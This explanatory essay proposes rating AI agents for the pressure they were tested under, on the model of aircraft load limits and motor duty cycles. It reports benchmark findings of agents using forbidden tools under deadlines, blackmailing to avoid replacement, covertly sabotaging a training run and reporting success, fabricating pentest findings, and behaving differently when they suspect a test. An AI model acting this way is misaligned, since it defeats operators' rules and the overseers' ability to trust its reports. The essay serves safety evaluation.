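# Operating envelopes for AI: limiting deployment to conditions within tested pressure

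## What an operating envelope is and how it carries over to AI

An operating envelope is a stated set of conditions within which people have tested a system and may use it. An aircraft's envelope covers speeds and loads, an electric motor's covers how long it may run before it must be stopped, and an automated car's covers the roads and weather its makers designed it for. A system may still work outside its envelope, but nobody has shown that it will, and using it there is not permitted.

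In AI, the idea of an operating envelope applies to agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as email, code or payment systems. An agent's task can conflict with its rules, for example when a deadline is an hour away, when the agent lacks permission to open a file it needs, or when an operator has threatened to replace the model. Pressure is any feature of a situation that makes breaking a rule more useful for the model's task or goal. Its strongest form is a goal conflict, in which the model cannot fully meet its goal while obeying its rules or its operator.

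An operating envelope for AI would limit a model to settings where the expected pressure stays below what the model has handled acceptably in tests. The violation rate is the share of tasks, at a given pressure, in which the model takes a forbidden action. The rated level is the highest pressure at which tests have shown an acceptable violation rate for a stated use. The envelope includes the rated level and specifies which tools the model has and how far it may act alone.

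In a hypothetical case, a firm wants an agent to pay its invoices. Testers find that the agent follows the approval rule when an approver answers its messages, but sometimes forges an approval when nobody answers and payment is due within the hour. The firm could restrict the agent to invoices due at least a week later, run it only when an approver is on duty, and deny it write access to the approval records. How far the firm can trust these restrictions depends on how closely a model under pressure resembles the machines for which engineers already set operating limits.

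### The flight envelope

In steady level flight, an aircraft's wings produce lift equal to its weight. In a turn or a pull-up they have to produce more, and the ratio of lift to weight is called the load factor, written n and measured in g. At a load factor of 3, the structure bears three times the aircraft's weight, according to the pilots' handbook from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. In a level turn, the load factor depends only on the angle of bank φ (n = 1/cos φ) and rises steeply from 2 g at 60 degrees to 5.76 g at 80.

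An aircraft strong enough for every load a pilot could produce would be too heavy to be useful. Designers instead build to a limit load, their estimate of the highest load the type will meet in normal operation. This figure depends first on the aircraft's intended use, and only then on the strength of its materials. It is 3.8 g for most small aircraft in the normal category and 6 g for acrobatic ones. Embry-Riddle's *Flight Maneuvers & Gusts*, a textbook chapter, gives 2.5 g as the usual figure for large airliners, which are not meant for acrobatics.

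The ultimate load is usually one and a half times the limit load. The US rule for airliners, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Strength and deformation* (2010), requires the structure to bear the limit load without harmful permanent bending and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing. A load between the two may leave the aircraft permanently bent. That margin is reserved for unexpected loads, and the FAA tells pilots not to use it deliberately. Manufacturers check both figures on the ground by loading a complete airframe in a rig, sometimes until it breaks, to learn how much margin remained and which part failed. The test airframe has to match the production aircraft, and manufacturers may not strengthen it just to pass.

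Engineers plot these limits on a diagram with speed on the horizontal axis and load factor on the vertical axis. The left-hand boundary is a curve because the speed at which an aircraft stalls, meaning its wings abruptly lose lift, rises with the square root of the load factor. At speed V, the hardest pull on the controls can therefore produce a load factor of n = (V/Vs)², where Vs is the stall speed in level flight. The limit load forms the top boundary and the never-exceed speed forms the right-hand one. The curve meets the top boundary at the manoeuvring speed.

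For an aircraft that stalls at 50 knots and has a limit load of 3.8 g, the manoeuvring speed is 50 × √3.8, about 97 knots. If the pilot pulls back hard on the controls at 80 knots, the load reaches (80/50)² = 2.56 g, and the wing stalls and loses lift before the structure is in danger. At 97 knots the same pull just reaches 3.8 g. At 120 knots it could reach 5.76 g, slightly above the ultimate load of 5.7 g, and the structure might fail.

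Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight maneuvering envelope*, a manufacturer must meet the strength requirements at every combination of speed and load on or inside the boundary, and must use the same boundary to determine the aircraft's structural operating limits. An envelope for AI would above all copy this use of a single boundary, permitting deployment only in conditions covered by the evidence.

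The boundary holds only for the conditions used to set it. Each diagram applies to one weight, and few people would guess that reducing the weight can lower a speed limit. AOPA's *Not so fast* (2019), an article for pilots by the aerobatics instructor Catherine Cavagnaro, describes an aircraft with a manoeuvring speed of 92 knots at full weight. With a lighter load, that speed falls to 81 knots, and an abrupt pull at the published 92 knots produces 4.9 g and significant damage. The manoeuvring speed also covers only one full movement of one control in smooth air, and the FAA warns that rapid alternating movements can break an aircraft below that speed. Engineers use turbulence statistics to draw a separate diagram for gusts, because pilots don't choose the gusts they meet.

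### Duty ratings and design domains

A motor's limit depends largely on heat, and therefore on how long it runs. The *Duty cycle guide* from the motor manufacturer Parvalux describes the International Electrotechnical Commission's duty types. Under continuous duty (S1), the motor can carry a constant load indefinitely because its temperature levels off at a safe value. Under short-time duty (S2), it can carry the load for a stated period, such as 40 minutes, and must then cool down completely. Under intermittent duty (S3), it alternates between work and rest in a repeating cycle, and its rating is the running time divided by the length of the cycle.

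The motor manual *Operating modes of the motor* bases its guide values for intermittent duty on a ten-minute cycle. A motor rated at 25% on that cycle may run for 2.5 minutes and must then stop for 7.5. Running it for 25 minutes at a stretch in every 100 would keep the same ratio but exceed the rating, because the windings would heat for ten times as long before they could cool.

A rating can therefore cover how often and for how long a load is applied, as well as its size. This matters for agents, which may meet a blocked task once a month in one deployment and all day in another. Some models may also get worse as the pressure continues, as a winding does, but this needs to be tested because the analogy is not evidence for it.

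Automated cars are a closer comparison for AI agents because they choose their own actions. Their makers call the conditions a system is designed for, such as kinds of road and weather, its operational design domain. As Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a system that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city roads or in bad weather. A design domain is defined by kinds of situation, which suits AI better than a single number does. But engineers can't calculate a corner of a list of road types or apply a safety factor of 1.5 to it. A written domain also doesn't stop a driver from using the system outside it, a problem that recurs in the American investigations of Tesla's Autopilot.

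### Whether the analogy holds for a model under pressure

Engineers can rely on limits like these because they can measure the load, they know how the machine responds to it, and the operator can see when the limit is near. None of these conditions fully holds for an AI model under pressure, though some come closer than others.

Pressure on an AI system is hard to measure because it has no common unit. The loads on an aircraft from turns, gusts and hard landings can all be measured in g, but nobody knows how much shorter a deadline must be to equal a threat of replacement. Testers can rank versions of a single situation, such as having a day, an hour or a minute to finish a task, and set a rated level at one of those steps. They can only guess how one series compares with another until someone tests the combinations.

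The same gust at the same speed jolts a light aircraft more than an airliner because, as Embry-Riddle shows, the extra load factor depends on the aircraft's weight per unit of wing area. Similarly, two AI models may get the same message and one of them may hardly react. An observer can describe the pressure applied to an agent, such as the wording of a deadline or a missing permission, but has no instrument to measure how strongly it affects the agent. The FAA warns pilots that the force they feel on the controls is not a reliable measure of load, since the leverage differs between aircraft. How urgent a prompt sounds to a human reader is probably no better a guide to its effect on a model.

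The analogy is weakest in how the system responds to its conditions. A wing's response follows from physics and can be checked with instruments. Before one flight, Cavagnaro calculated that a snap roll, a spin entered by an abrupt pull, would produce 3 g from an entry speed of 80 knots, and the accelerometer then read 3.0. No comparable formula predicts what an AI model will do from a description of its situation. The general reason, according to Khlaaf, is that a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. She also argues against carrying over methods from hardware safety, which rely on measured rates of random failure in parts. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause in the design and can recur whenever the conditions that triggered them recur.

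Khlaaf's argument is partly an objection to envelopes themselves. A violation rate is a failure rate, and if one odd phrase in an email reliably triggers the forbidden action, a rate averaged over tasks without that phrase is a poor forecast. The argument is also a strong objection to borrowing the factor of safety. Load tests support the 1.5 factor used for aircraft, as do hundreds of thousands of hours of flying for the gust requirements. For AI, it is unclear what 1.5 times a threat would mean, or whether a model just above its rated level gets slightly worse or fails suddenly. But the argument is a much weaker objection to approving a system only for stated conditions, which Khlaaf herself recommends. Not knowing how a model responds to greater pressure is a reason to stay close to what the tests covered. Testers have to find that response by experiment, recording the violation rate as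 they raise the pressure, and repeat the work when the model or its tools change, much as a lighter aircraft needs a new diagram.

Unlike a wing, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. The rated level would then be too high, and the test itself would not show by how much.

Pilots can tell when they are nearing the limits of the envelope. The airspeed indicator has a yellow arc for caution and a red line at the never-exceed speed, and an experienced pilot can judge the load from the pressure of the seat. An AI agent's output can be misleading about whether the agent is in trouble. Buchanan, a security architect at Lloyds Banking Group, describes an agent he built at home to survey a deliberately vulnerable web application, as a penetration tester would before an attack. The agent surveyed the public copy on the internet because nothing in its instructions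 confined it to the isolated copy in his lab. When it could not complete some of the steps cleanly, it made up plausible findings. A step that will not complete is a very mild form of pressure, but the agent still reported the failed work as if it were finished.

Buchanan stopped the agent from wandering by restricting it to the lab's network addresses. He also required it to return the raw output of its tools alongside its conclusions, so that he could check for invented findings. This was a single home experiment with no reported number of runs, and the fabrication may owe more to language models' general tendency to produce plausible text than to pressure. Still, the second fix is a kind of instrument for checking the agent's conclusions, and Buchanan had to build it himself.

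Accelerometers are uncommon in training aircraft, so most student pilots cannot read the load on the aircraft. They can read and control their airspeed, and if they stay below the manoeuvring speed, a single hard pull on the controls cannot take the load past its limit. Similarly, a company that deploys an agent cannot directly measure the pressure on the model, but it can see and set much of what produces that pressure, such as deadlines, permissions and whether there is a person to ask. An envelope defined by these settings would still need tests to show that they keep the violation rate down. Like the manoeuvring speed, which does not account for gusts, it would not cover outside events such as a hostile email or a service that breaks in the middle of a task. The company would need to estimate how often those happen.

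### Proposals and practice

The operating envelope is still mostly a proposal as a way of limiting AI models in general. Khlaaf proposed one in March 2023 for Trail of Bits, a security company. She argues that most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties without regard to where it will operate, and that general-purpose models have too many uses for their risks to be assessed this way. Aviation regulators instead certify a particular design against particular requirements, rather than vehicles in general.

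Her design domain for AI has categories for the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm can arise, the protected characteristics of those it may affect, and the assets at stake. A model that serves several applications needs a risk assessment for each. Pressure is not one of the categories, but she encourages users to add their own, and pressure would fit. That June, Trail of Bits (2023) proposed the idea to the US government in response to a consultation on AI accountability, arguing that accountability requires a defined context. Others have since worked on formal design domains specifically for agents.

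Buchanan proposes a "flight envelope" for agents, consisting of approved tools, isolated environments, narrowly defined tasks, monitoring, and human approval for certain steps. His article is an opinion piece, and the only example he gives of the envelope in use is his home lab.

Companies do already sell the separate parts of his list. Salesforce's *Define the Agent Guardrails*, a training page for customers, describes guardrails that set the operational boundaries of each agent. UiPath, which sells automation software, lets customers apply guardrails to an agent's instructions, to its exchanges with the language model, and to the inputs and outputs of its tools. ICAEW's *Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2* (2026), from a professional body for accountants, similarly advises ordinary businesses to limit data sources and system access, test the agent before deployment and keep people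 involved.

Limits on data, tools and access determine what an agent can reach. They would have kept Buchanan's agent inside his lab but would not have stopped it from inventing results there. A rated level would have to address failures like invented results. To set one, testers have to block the task on purpose, make the situation steadily worse, and tally what the model does.

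## Testing a model at rising pressure

To find a rated level, testers need a task, a rule, and two ways of completing the task, one of which breaks the rule. The hypothetical invoice agent could get an approval by asking the approver or by writing one into the records itself. Both ways have to look workable to the agent, because otherwise its choice may only reflect which tool it thinks is better. The agent also has to know the rule, or a violation may be a misunderstanding.

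Testers then pick the kinds of pressure likely in deployment and write each one as a series of steps. For example, a deadline can move from next month to next week to the next hour. They run the task many times at each step, and also with no pressure, and record whether the agent kept the rule, broke it, gave up or asked a person for help. The firm can then plot the violation rates as a curve and use it to find the rated level.

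Some runs should be cases where giving way is correct. Otherwise, an agent that never gives way would get a perfect score and be of little use. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) reports an experiment on disputes over facts rather than rules. When the user was wrong, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Pro gave way 0.7% of the time after a neutral message and 21.3% of the time when the user persisted. When the user was right, persistence raised the rate from 4.8% to 82.8%, so the model was still telling the two situations apart. Runs with only mistaken users would not have shown this. The invoice agent would need some runs in which a late, oddly worded approval is genuine.

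Steps like these rank pressure only within one kind. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) proposes a common scale, the ratio of the work a task still requires to the capacity the agent has left. An agent that needs 40 more tool calls and has 20 left would have a ratio of 2. Deadlines, budgets and broken tools could all be measured on that scale. But a threat to replace the model changes neither quantity, so the ratio can't cover everything that might push an agent into breaking a rule.

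### PropensityBench

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models this way. Its 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes a model's attempts to copy itself or gather resources without permission. Each scenario gives the agent a job, a task and a set of simulated tools. One tool completes the task safely, while another does so by dangerous means. The agent's instructions name the dangerous tool, forbid its use and describe the harm it would do.

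The permitted tool always fails. Its error message reports a fault in the system behind the tool, so the agent has nothing to repair. The agent can keep trying, give up, or call the forbidden tool. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), by Jiang and Tang, also studies agents that cannot finish their task within the rules.

The benchmark applies pressure through six kinds of messages: time, money, scarce resources, threats to the model, offers of power, and weaker oversight. It labels the last kind "evaluation awareness", which is confusing because those messages tell the agent that people will review fewer of its actions. Each kind combines five components. For time, they include the deadline, which shrinks from over six months to under an hour, and the share of operations that a delay would affect, which grows from under 5% to over 95%. The sender's rank also rises, from automated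 notifications to senior executives and board members.

A run begins with the task alone, and the agent gets up to twelve turns. It then receives increasingly strong pressure messages through twelve levels, with up to twelve turns at each level. If the agent gives up, the next message follows at once. The run ends when the agent calls the forbidden tool or gets through the last level, after at most 156 turns. Each scenario is paired with six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tasks.

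Averaged over the twelve models, the violation rate was 18.6% with no pressure and 46.9% by the highest level. The second figure counts every task in which the model broke the rule at that level or any earlier one. With no pressure, the rates for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash were 3.6% and 3.7%, so a safety test without pressure would have found almost no difference between them. By the twelfth level, Sonnet 4 had reached 12.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 77.8%.

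When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools, the models said no in more than 99% of cases on average. Asking a model about its rules is therefore no substitute for observing its behavior. General ability was also a poor predictor of violations. The correlation between models' violation rates and their scores on LMArena, a popular ranking of language models, was about 0.10.

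The average rates for the six kinds of pressure were all between 42.8% and 49.0%, but individual models' rates varied far more from one kind to another. GPT-4o broke the rule in 35.7% of tasks under threats to itself and in 55.2% when the messages described weaker oversight. Sonnet 4 broke it in 7.2% of tasks when offered power and in 17.3% when resources were scarce. Sonnet 4's rate also differed by subject, from 3.7% in biosecurity to 21.2% in self-proliferation. A single rated level for the whole model would hide these differences, so a firm would do better to rate the model separately for each kind of task and pressure.

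These rates are not a reliable guide to how a model would behave in an accounts department, because the scenarios involve weapons and hacking and the tools are simulated. Language models also wrote the scenarios, and some of those Gemini and OpenAI models were among the ones tested, though human reviewers removed incoherent scenarios. The comparisons between models, and between pressure and no pressure, are probably more reliable than any single percentage.

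### Why the average breaking point is not a rating

Sehwag and colleagues also report the average level at which each model's violations happened. This average covers only the tasks in which the model broke the rule, so it doesn't reflect how often the model failed. GPT-4o looks sturdier on this measure, with an average of 5.8 against 1.8 for Sonnet 4, even though it broke the rule in 46.1% of tasks and Sonnet 4 did so in 12.2%. A model that failed once in a thousand tasks, at level 1, would score worse than a model that failed every time at level 11.

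A rating needs violations as a share of all tasks. The benchmark's results include how each model's violations were spread over the pressure levels, and multiplying that spread by the model's overall violation rate gives a rough curve. In the table below, the middle three columns are calculated this way and the outer two are published figures.

| Model | No pressure | By level 1 | By level 3 | By level 6 | By level 12 |
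|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 7% | 10% | 12% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 14% | 18% | 30% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 31% | 64% | 76% | 77.8% |

If a firm would accept a violation rate of 5%, which is very lax for tasks like these, it could use any of the four models when there is no pressure, but none of them at level 1. If it would accept only 1%, it could not use any of them, even without pressure.

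The curves are steepest at the mildest pressure. On average across the twelve models, 23.3% of violations came at level 1 and only 10.0% at level 2. A tester setting a limit would need several more steps between no pressure and level 1, and could probably skip most of the top half of the scale.

Of the tasks in which Gemini 2.0 Flash had not yet broken the rule, it broke it in about 28% at level 1 and about 11% at level 5. This drop does not show that severe pressure adds little, because most of the tasks in which the model broke the rule easily had ended before level 5, leaving those in which it was least likely to break it. To measure the effect of level 5 alone, testers would have to start new runs at that level.

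### Separating level from duration

A related problem with raising the pressure during a run is that level and duration increase together, so the results can't show which of them caused a violation. The model keeps the whole history in its context, so an agent at level 6 has read six messages and may have spent more than 70 turns on a tool that doesn't work. A one-hour deadline may have quite a different effect at the start of a task than after 70 turns of failure.

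It matters whether run length or urgency causes the harm, because an operator can easily cap the length of a run but can't stop a customer from writing an urgent email. If run length causes most of the harm, the envelope should set a maximum running time followed by a fresh start, like a motor's short-time rating.

Some evidence suggests that the messages prompted GPT-4o's violations, since more than 90% of them came immediately after a new message. But GPT-4o also gave up at about half of the levels, and its next input after giving up was always a message. The test's design may therefore explain part of that figure.

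*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) uses a better design. Agents do economic jobs, such as managing a portfolio or setting wages, for 30 periods, remembering earlier periods as their performance targets rise. Each run has a matched control of the same length in which the target stays at its first value. Any gap between the two runs is then due to the rising target, and a change between the early and late periods of the control would point to an effect of duration. Some agents that followed the rules at first began to break them as the targets rose.

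In a separate set of 828 single decisions, Ling and colleagues varied the source of the pressure. It came from a user who asked the agent to break a rule, from someone else, such as a manager, who pressed for it, or only from a target the agent had to meet. In portfolio management, where a rule capped the size of a position, all eight models kept to the cap when the user asked them to exceed it. When the only pressure was a return target, two of them exceeded the cap in 92% and 94% of their actions. Both would have passed a test in which the user asked them to break the rule.

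They leave out tasks where the agent did nothing when they calculate its violation rate. If an agent breaks the rule in 6 tasks, acts properly in 54 and does nothing in 40, its violation rate is 10% by their method and 6% as a share of all tasks. Either method is defensible, but a firm has to use the same one for its test and its limit.

### Tool names are part of the test

Sehwag and colleagues repeated their test after giving the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names. For example, "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" became "enable_direct_log_access_mode". The tool did the same thing as before, and the instructions still forbade it and described the harm. The average violation rate by the highest pressure level rose from 46.9% to 64.2%. The rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3% for o4-mini and from 12.2% to 47.1% for Sonnet 4, but barely changed for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already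 at 77.8%.

Real software rarely labels dangerous functions as such. The command that lets an invoice agent forge an approval is probably called something like "update_record". If a test gave its tools alarming names, the resulting rated level would be far too high for that agent, and the models that look best in the table above are among those most affected. The agent tested should match the one deployed, including its tools and their names.

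An agent's instructions also affect how safely it behaves. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve agents in 1,072 scenarios under two versions of their instructions. In one version the agent read that it was trusted to operate independently, and in the other that actions outside normal operations were strictly prohibited. The warning lowered the rate of unsafe behaviour in most risk categories. If a firm tests an agent with the warning and then drops the warning from the live system, the rating does not cover the agent it has deployed.

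### Goal conflicts, threats and newer models

A threat to the model is one of six kinds of pressure in PropensityBench. *Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, June 2025) examined such threats alongside goal conflict. A model worked inside a fictional company and read the company's emails. In some conditions, the company's plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal, but the model faced no threat. In others, the company was about to replace the model, but there was no conflict over goals. According to the summary in *I must delete the evidence* (2026), models acted against the company when they faced competing goals or replacement, and some resorted to blackmail.

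By testing the threat of replacement and conflicting instructions separately, a firm can learn which conditions its envelope has to exclude. The firm can promise never to tell an agent about plans to replace it, but can't promise that the agent's instructions will never conflict, because ordinary work is full of competing targets and rules.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail evaluation, where Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed in up to 96% of runs. How well this score predicts behaviour in other situations depends on how the models were trained. Training on scenarios very like the test reduced misbehaviour but did not improve results on a broader assessment that Anthropic had kept out of training. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero through such training, but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations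 much more often than Opus 4.5.

Other training methods generalized better. In one experiment, training a model on good behaviour in test-like scenarios only cut its misbehaviour rate from 22% to 15%, while adding the reasons for that behaviour cut it to 3%. Training on a small set of examples in which the model advises a user on an ethical dilemma worked equally well, although they were nothing like the test. Anthropic still says its audits are not good enough to rule out catastrophic autonomous actions. The practical lesson for an envelope is to keep some test scenarios secret from whoever trains the model.

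Another weakness of the perfect score is that the model often remarked that it was being tested. For this reason, Anthropic chose not to publish full results on these scenarios in the Haiku 4.5 system card, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in 14 models. In one scenario, the agent works on a research project at an AI company and has objected to a training run. The project lead overrules it, restricts its right to post, and queues the run. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the run in 19 of 20 trials and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one of those 11, it replaced the approved data with zeros and reported a normal success. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the ten other models in this scenario never did.

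Open interference was much more common, and it varied between versions of one model. Opus 4.5 changed or stopped the run without permission in 8 of 20 trials, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. With so few trials, chance could explain most of these differences, but the drop from 13 to 2 is too large for that (the 95% intervals are about 43–82% and 3–30%). The rates followed no clear trend from one version to the next, so a rating for Opus 4.6 would be a poor guide to Opus 4.7.

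Lynch and colleagues warn against using their numbers to rank models, since they searched for scenarios that made particular models fail. Each scenario also applies only one level of pressure, so it can show that a model fails at that level but not the level at which it starts to fail.

Other 2026 results are just as uneven. In Ling and colleagues' single-decision tests, GPT-5.4 broke numerical rules such as wage floors in 3.5% of its actions but misused private information in 33.0%. For GLM-5, the figures were 2.7% and 41.7%. Jia and colleagues judged 47.1% of episodes unsafe on average, across a group that included recent models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and older ones such as GPT-4o mini. That is close to PropensityBench's 46.9%, but the tasks and scoring differ too much for the match to mean anything. Newer models seem to have learned to keep clearly stated rules and to avoid the specific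 failures that made headlines in 2025. Whether that protects a particular deployment can only be established by testing that deployment.

### Who decides that a rule was broken

PropensityBench is simple to score because a violation is a call to the forbidden tool, which the log records. Many other tests, including those of Lynch and colleagues, use a second language model as a judge. This is sometimes unavoidable, for instance when scoring whether a report left out something important.

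The result can depend heavily on the judge. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) had judges score how well seven models kept to their constraints over a conversation. Under pressure, the share of low-scoring runs rose from 1.9% to 12.3% with one judge, from 0.6% to 4.3% with another, and from 56.6% to 76.0% after a change to the judge's prompt. Knowing that pressure raises the rate isn't enough to set a rated level, because a firm has to compare the rate itself with a limit, and here the rate under pressure could be 4% or 76%.

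Judges may also have a stake in the result. Lynch and colleagues gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether Sonnet had followed the instruction. Opus 4.8 mislabeled 74.4% of cases when the prompt said that transcripts marked non-compliant would be used to train such refusals away, and 3.3% when the prompt said the opposite. With a stricter definition of compliance, it labeled 92.2% of cases correctly, even with the original wording about training.

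The transcripts were chosen to cover subjects that Claude models tend to care about, and most judges from other companies did much better. Still, the remedies take little effort. Testers can score from the log wherever possible, define a violation narrowly, keep the purpose of the test out of the judge's prompt, and have people check a sample.

### How many runs a rating needs

Suppose a model breaks the rule with probability p in each run and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no violations in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, since e^(−3) ≈ 0.05. So if testers see no violations in about 3/p runs, they can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below p. If the rate were p or higher, they would see no violations at most 5% of the time.

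Testers need about 3,000 runs without a violation to claim a violation rate below 0.1%, and about 30,000 to claim one below 0.01%. In general, claiming a rate below p takes about 3/p runs with no violations, or about 4.7/p runs with one. A tester who sees one violation in 3,000 runs therefore has to continue to a total of about 4,700 without another before claiming a rate below 0.1%.

In another scenario from Lynch and colleagues, a company founder wants to hide a payment to himself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tampered with the records in none of 20 runs, which by the rule of three supports a rate below about 15%. The ten models that never secretly sabotaged the training run had 200 clean runs between them, which gives a limit of 1.5% for the ten together, but the limit for any one of them is still about 15%.

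Testing six kinds of pressure at twelve levels, with 3,000 runs for each combination, takes 216,000 runs. A firm can avoid most of these runs by testing only the kinds of pressure it expects, at the highest level it wants to allow, and assuming that the model does no worse at lower levels. That assumption needs checking, because *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark on workplace norms, found models breaking norms less often when offered a personal reward. Curves like PropensityBench's can't test the assumption, because they add each level's violations to the earlier ones and so can never fall.

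Independence is the harder condition to meet. Thousands of runs of one scenario show little about how the model behaves in others. The blackmail suite in the Haiku 4.5 system card consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios, so 3,000 clean runs on it would not support a failure rate of 0.1% for anything else. Even PropensityBench has only 979 distinct scenarios, and if each counts as one trial, a clean result could not put the upper bound on the failure rate below about 0.3%. Khlaaf's point about systematic failures is another reason to add new scenarios rather than repeat old ones.

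### Models that recognise a test

If a model recognises the test, 30,000 clean runs only give testers a very precise figure for its behaviour in tests.

Models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested. In Lynch and colleagues' training-run scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 60% of runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 25%, and models from other companies in 0–10%. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link such remarks to more refusals and inflated safety scores. There is also causal evidence. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its remarks about being tested, and that in some cases the model then misbehaved more.

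Suspecting a test can have little effect on a model's behavior, and the direction of the effect varies. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes work on open-weight models in which adding or deleting remarks about being tested had at most small effects on their answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a test more often than any other model and also sabotaged the most. It acted covertly in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't, but these are too few runs to show a difference.

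Counting the answers in which a model voices suspicion of a test probably understates evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six open-weight models. They measured the difference in each model's internal activity between a prompt that mentioned a real user and one that mentioned an evaluator, then used it to sort new prompts. In every model, this measure ranked a benchmark question as more test-like than an ordinary user's message more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of suspicion, and the measure barely predicted which answers did.

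Benchmark questions differ from users' messages in many ways besides being tests, so some of that signal may reflect style. It also doesn't show that the models acted on what they detected. But it does mean that when a model voices no suspicion, that is weak evidence that it believed the scenario was real. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model voiced suspicion so often that the evaluator considered its tests unreliable.

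No one has a correction factor for a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Testers can report the share of runs in which the model voiced suspicion, compare its violation rates in runs with and without it, and refuse to set a rated level when that share is high. They can also make the test harder to recognise. Few working days include a tool that fails every time, followed by a dozen increasingly desperate messages from ever more senior people. Old tickets, real tool names and deadlines from the firm's own records would look more natural, but those records will contain few examples of the severe pressure that the firm most needs to test.

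## Setting the limit from test results and expected use

Testing gives a firm a violation rate for each level of pressure. To set a limit, the firm decides what rate it can accept, finds the highest level of pressure that meets it, and leaves a margin for error. It then compares that limit with its exposure, which is how often the deployment will bring each level of pressure. An agent that rarely breaks a rule in tests can still do a lot of damage if it is often under pressure, as in a department where every invoice is late.

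### Acceptable rates by severity

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks and so have the same accuracy score. But one of them twice permanently deletes shared documents, and once overwrites a configuration file that engineers need hours to rebuild. A single acceptable violation rate would also fail to distinguish severe failures from minor ones, so a firm needs a separate rate for each class of harm.

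Aircraft engineers already decide how often each function may fail by assessing how critical it is, as Levy and Perl (2026) explain in *Bounding the Black Box*. For flight control, the limit is one failure in a billion hours of operation. Levy and Perl want a public authority to set such a number for an AI system, along with the range of inputs it covers, before anyone tests the system against it. Setting the number first stops a firm from looking at its results and then deciding that they are acceptable.

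They found no major framework for AI, including the EU's AI Act, that states acceptable risk in numbers. Developers' own documents have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for quantifying its risk tolerance. That developer describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but gives no acceptable probability for it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises a Google DeepMind paper for leaving severe harm undefined, where a carmaker would use a scale of injuries. DeepMind has argued elsewhere that society should decide which harms count as severe. That is reasonable for catastrophes, but a firm using an AI agent to process invoices still has to choose its own numbers.

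The rates below are invented, and the last column applies the 3/p rule for runs without a violation.

| What the invoice agent does | Acceptable rate at any permitted level | Clean runs needed at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a genuine invoice without a valid approval | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |
| Pays the wrong supplier a sum that the bank can recall | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Wipes the payment records for good | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

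The firm might base the first rate on how often its own clerks skip an approval. It should not combine the three rows into one score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls for making clear whether the steps on a severity scale are equal intervals or mark a jump to catastrophe. If an unapproved payment scores 1 and wiped records score 10, a combined score would treat ten unapproved payments as equal to losing the records, even though losing the records is much worse.

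### From violation rates to a limit

Suppose the agent handles 100,000 invoices a month. At low pressure, payment is not due for at least a week and an approver is on duty. At middle pressure, payment is due within days and the approver is slow to answer. At high pressure, payment is due within the hour and nobody answers. The agent commits a violation if it pays without a valid approval, and its violation rates in tests are 0.01%, 0.1% and 2% respectively. The firm accepts a rate of up to 0.2%, so the rated level is middle pressure, the highest level that meets this limit.

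To find out how many violations to expect, the firm also needs the share of invoices at each level:

expected violations = number of tasks × Σ (share of tasks at a level × violation rate at that level)

| Pressure | Share of tasks | Tasks a month | Violation rate | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 95,000 | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| Middle | 4.5% | 4,500 | 0.1% | 4.5 |
| High | 0.5% | 500 | 2% | 10 |
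| All | 100% | 100,000 | | 24 |

Excluding high pressure removes 10 of the 24 violations and means giving up 0.5% of the work, or 50 invoices for each violation removed. Excluding middle pressure as well would remove another 4.5, but would mean giving up 1,000 invoices for each. The remaining 9.5 happen under hardly any pressure, so the firm can only reduce them with a better model or a check on every payment.

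Clerks still have to pay the 500 excluded invoices, with the same deadline and the same missing approver. If they also skip the approval 2% of the time, the exclusion only moves the ten violations from the agent to the clerks.

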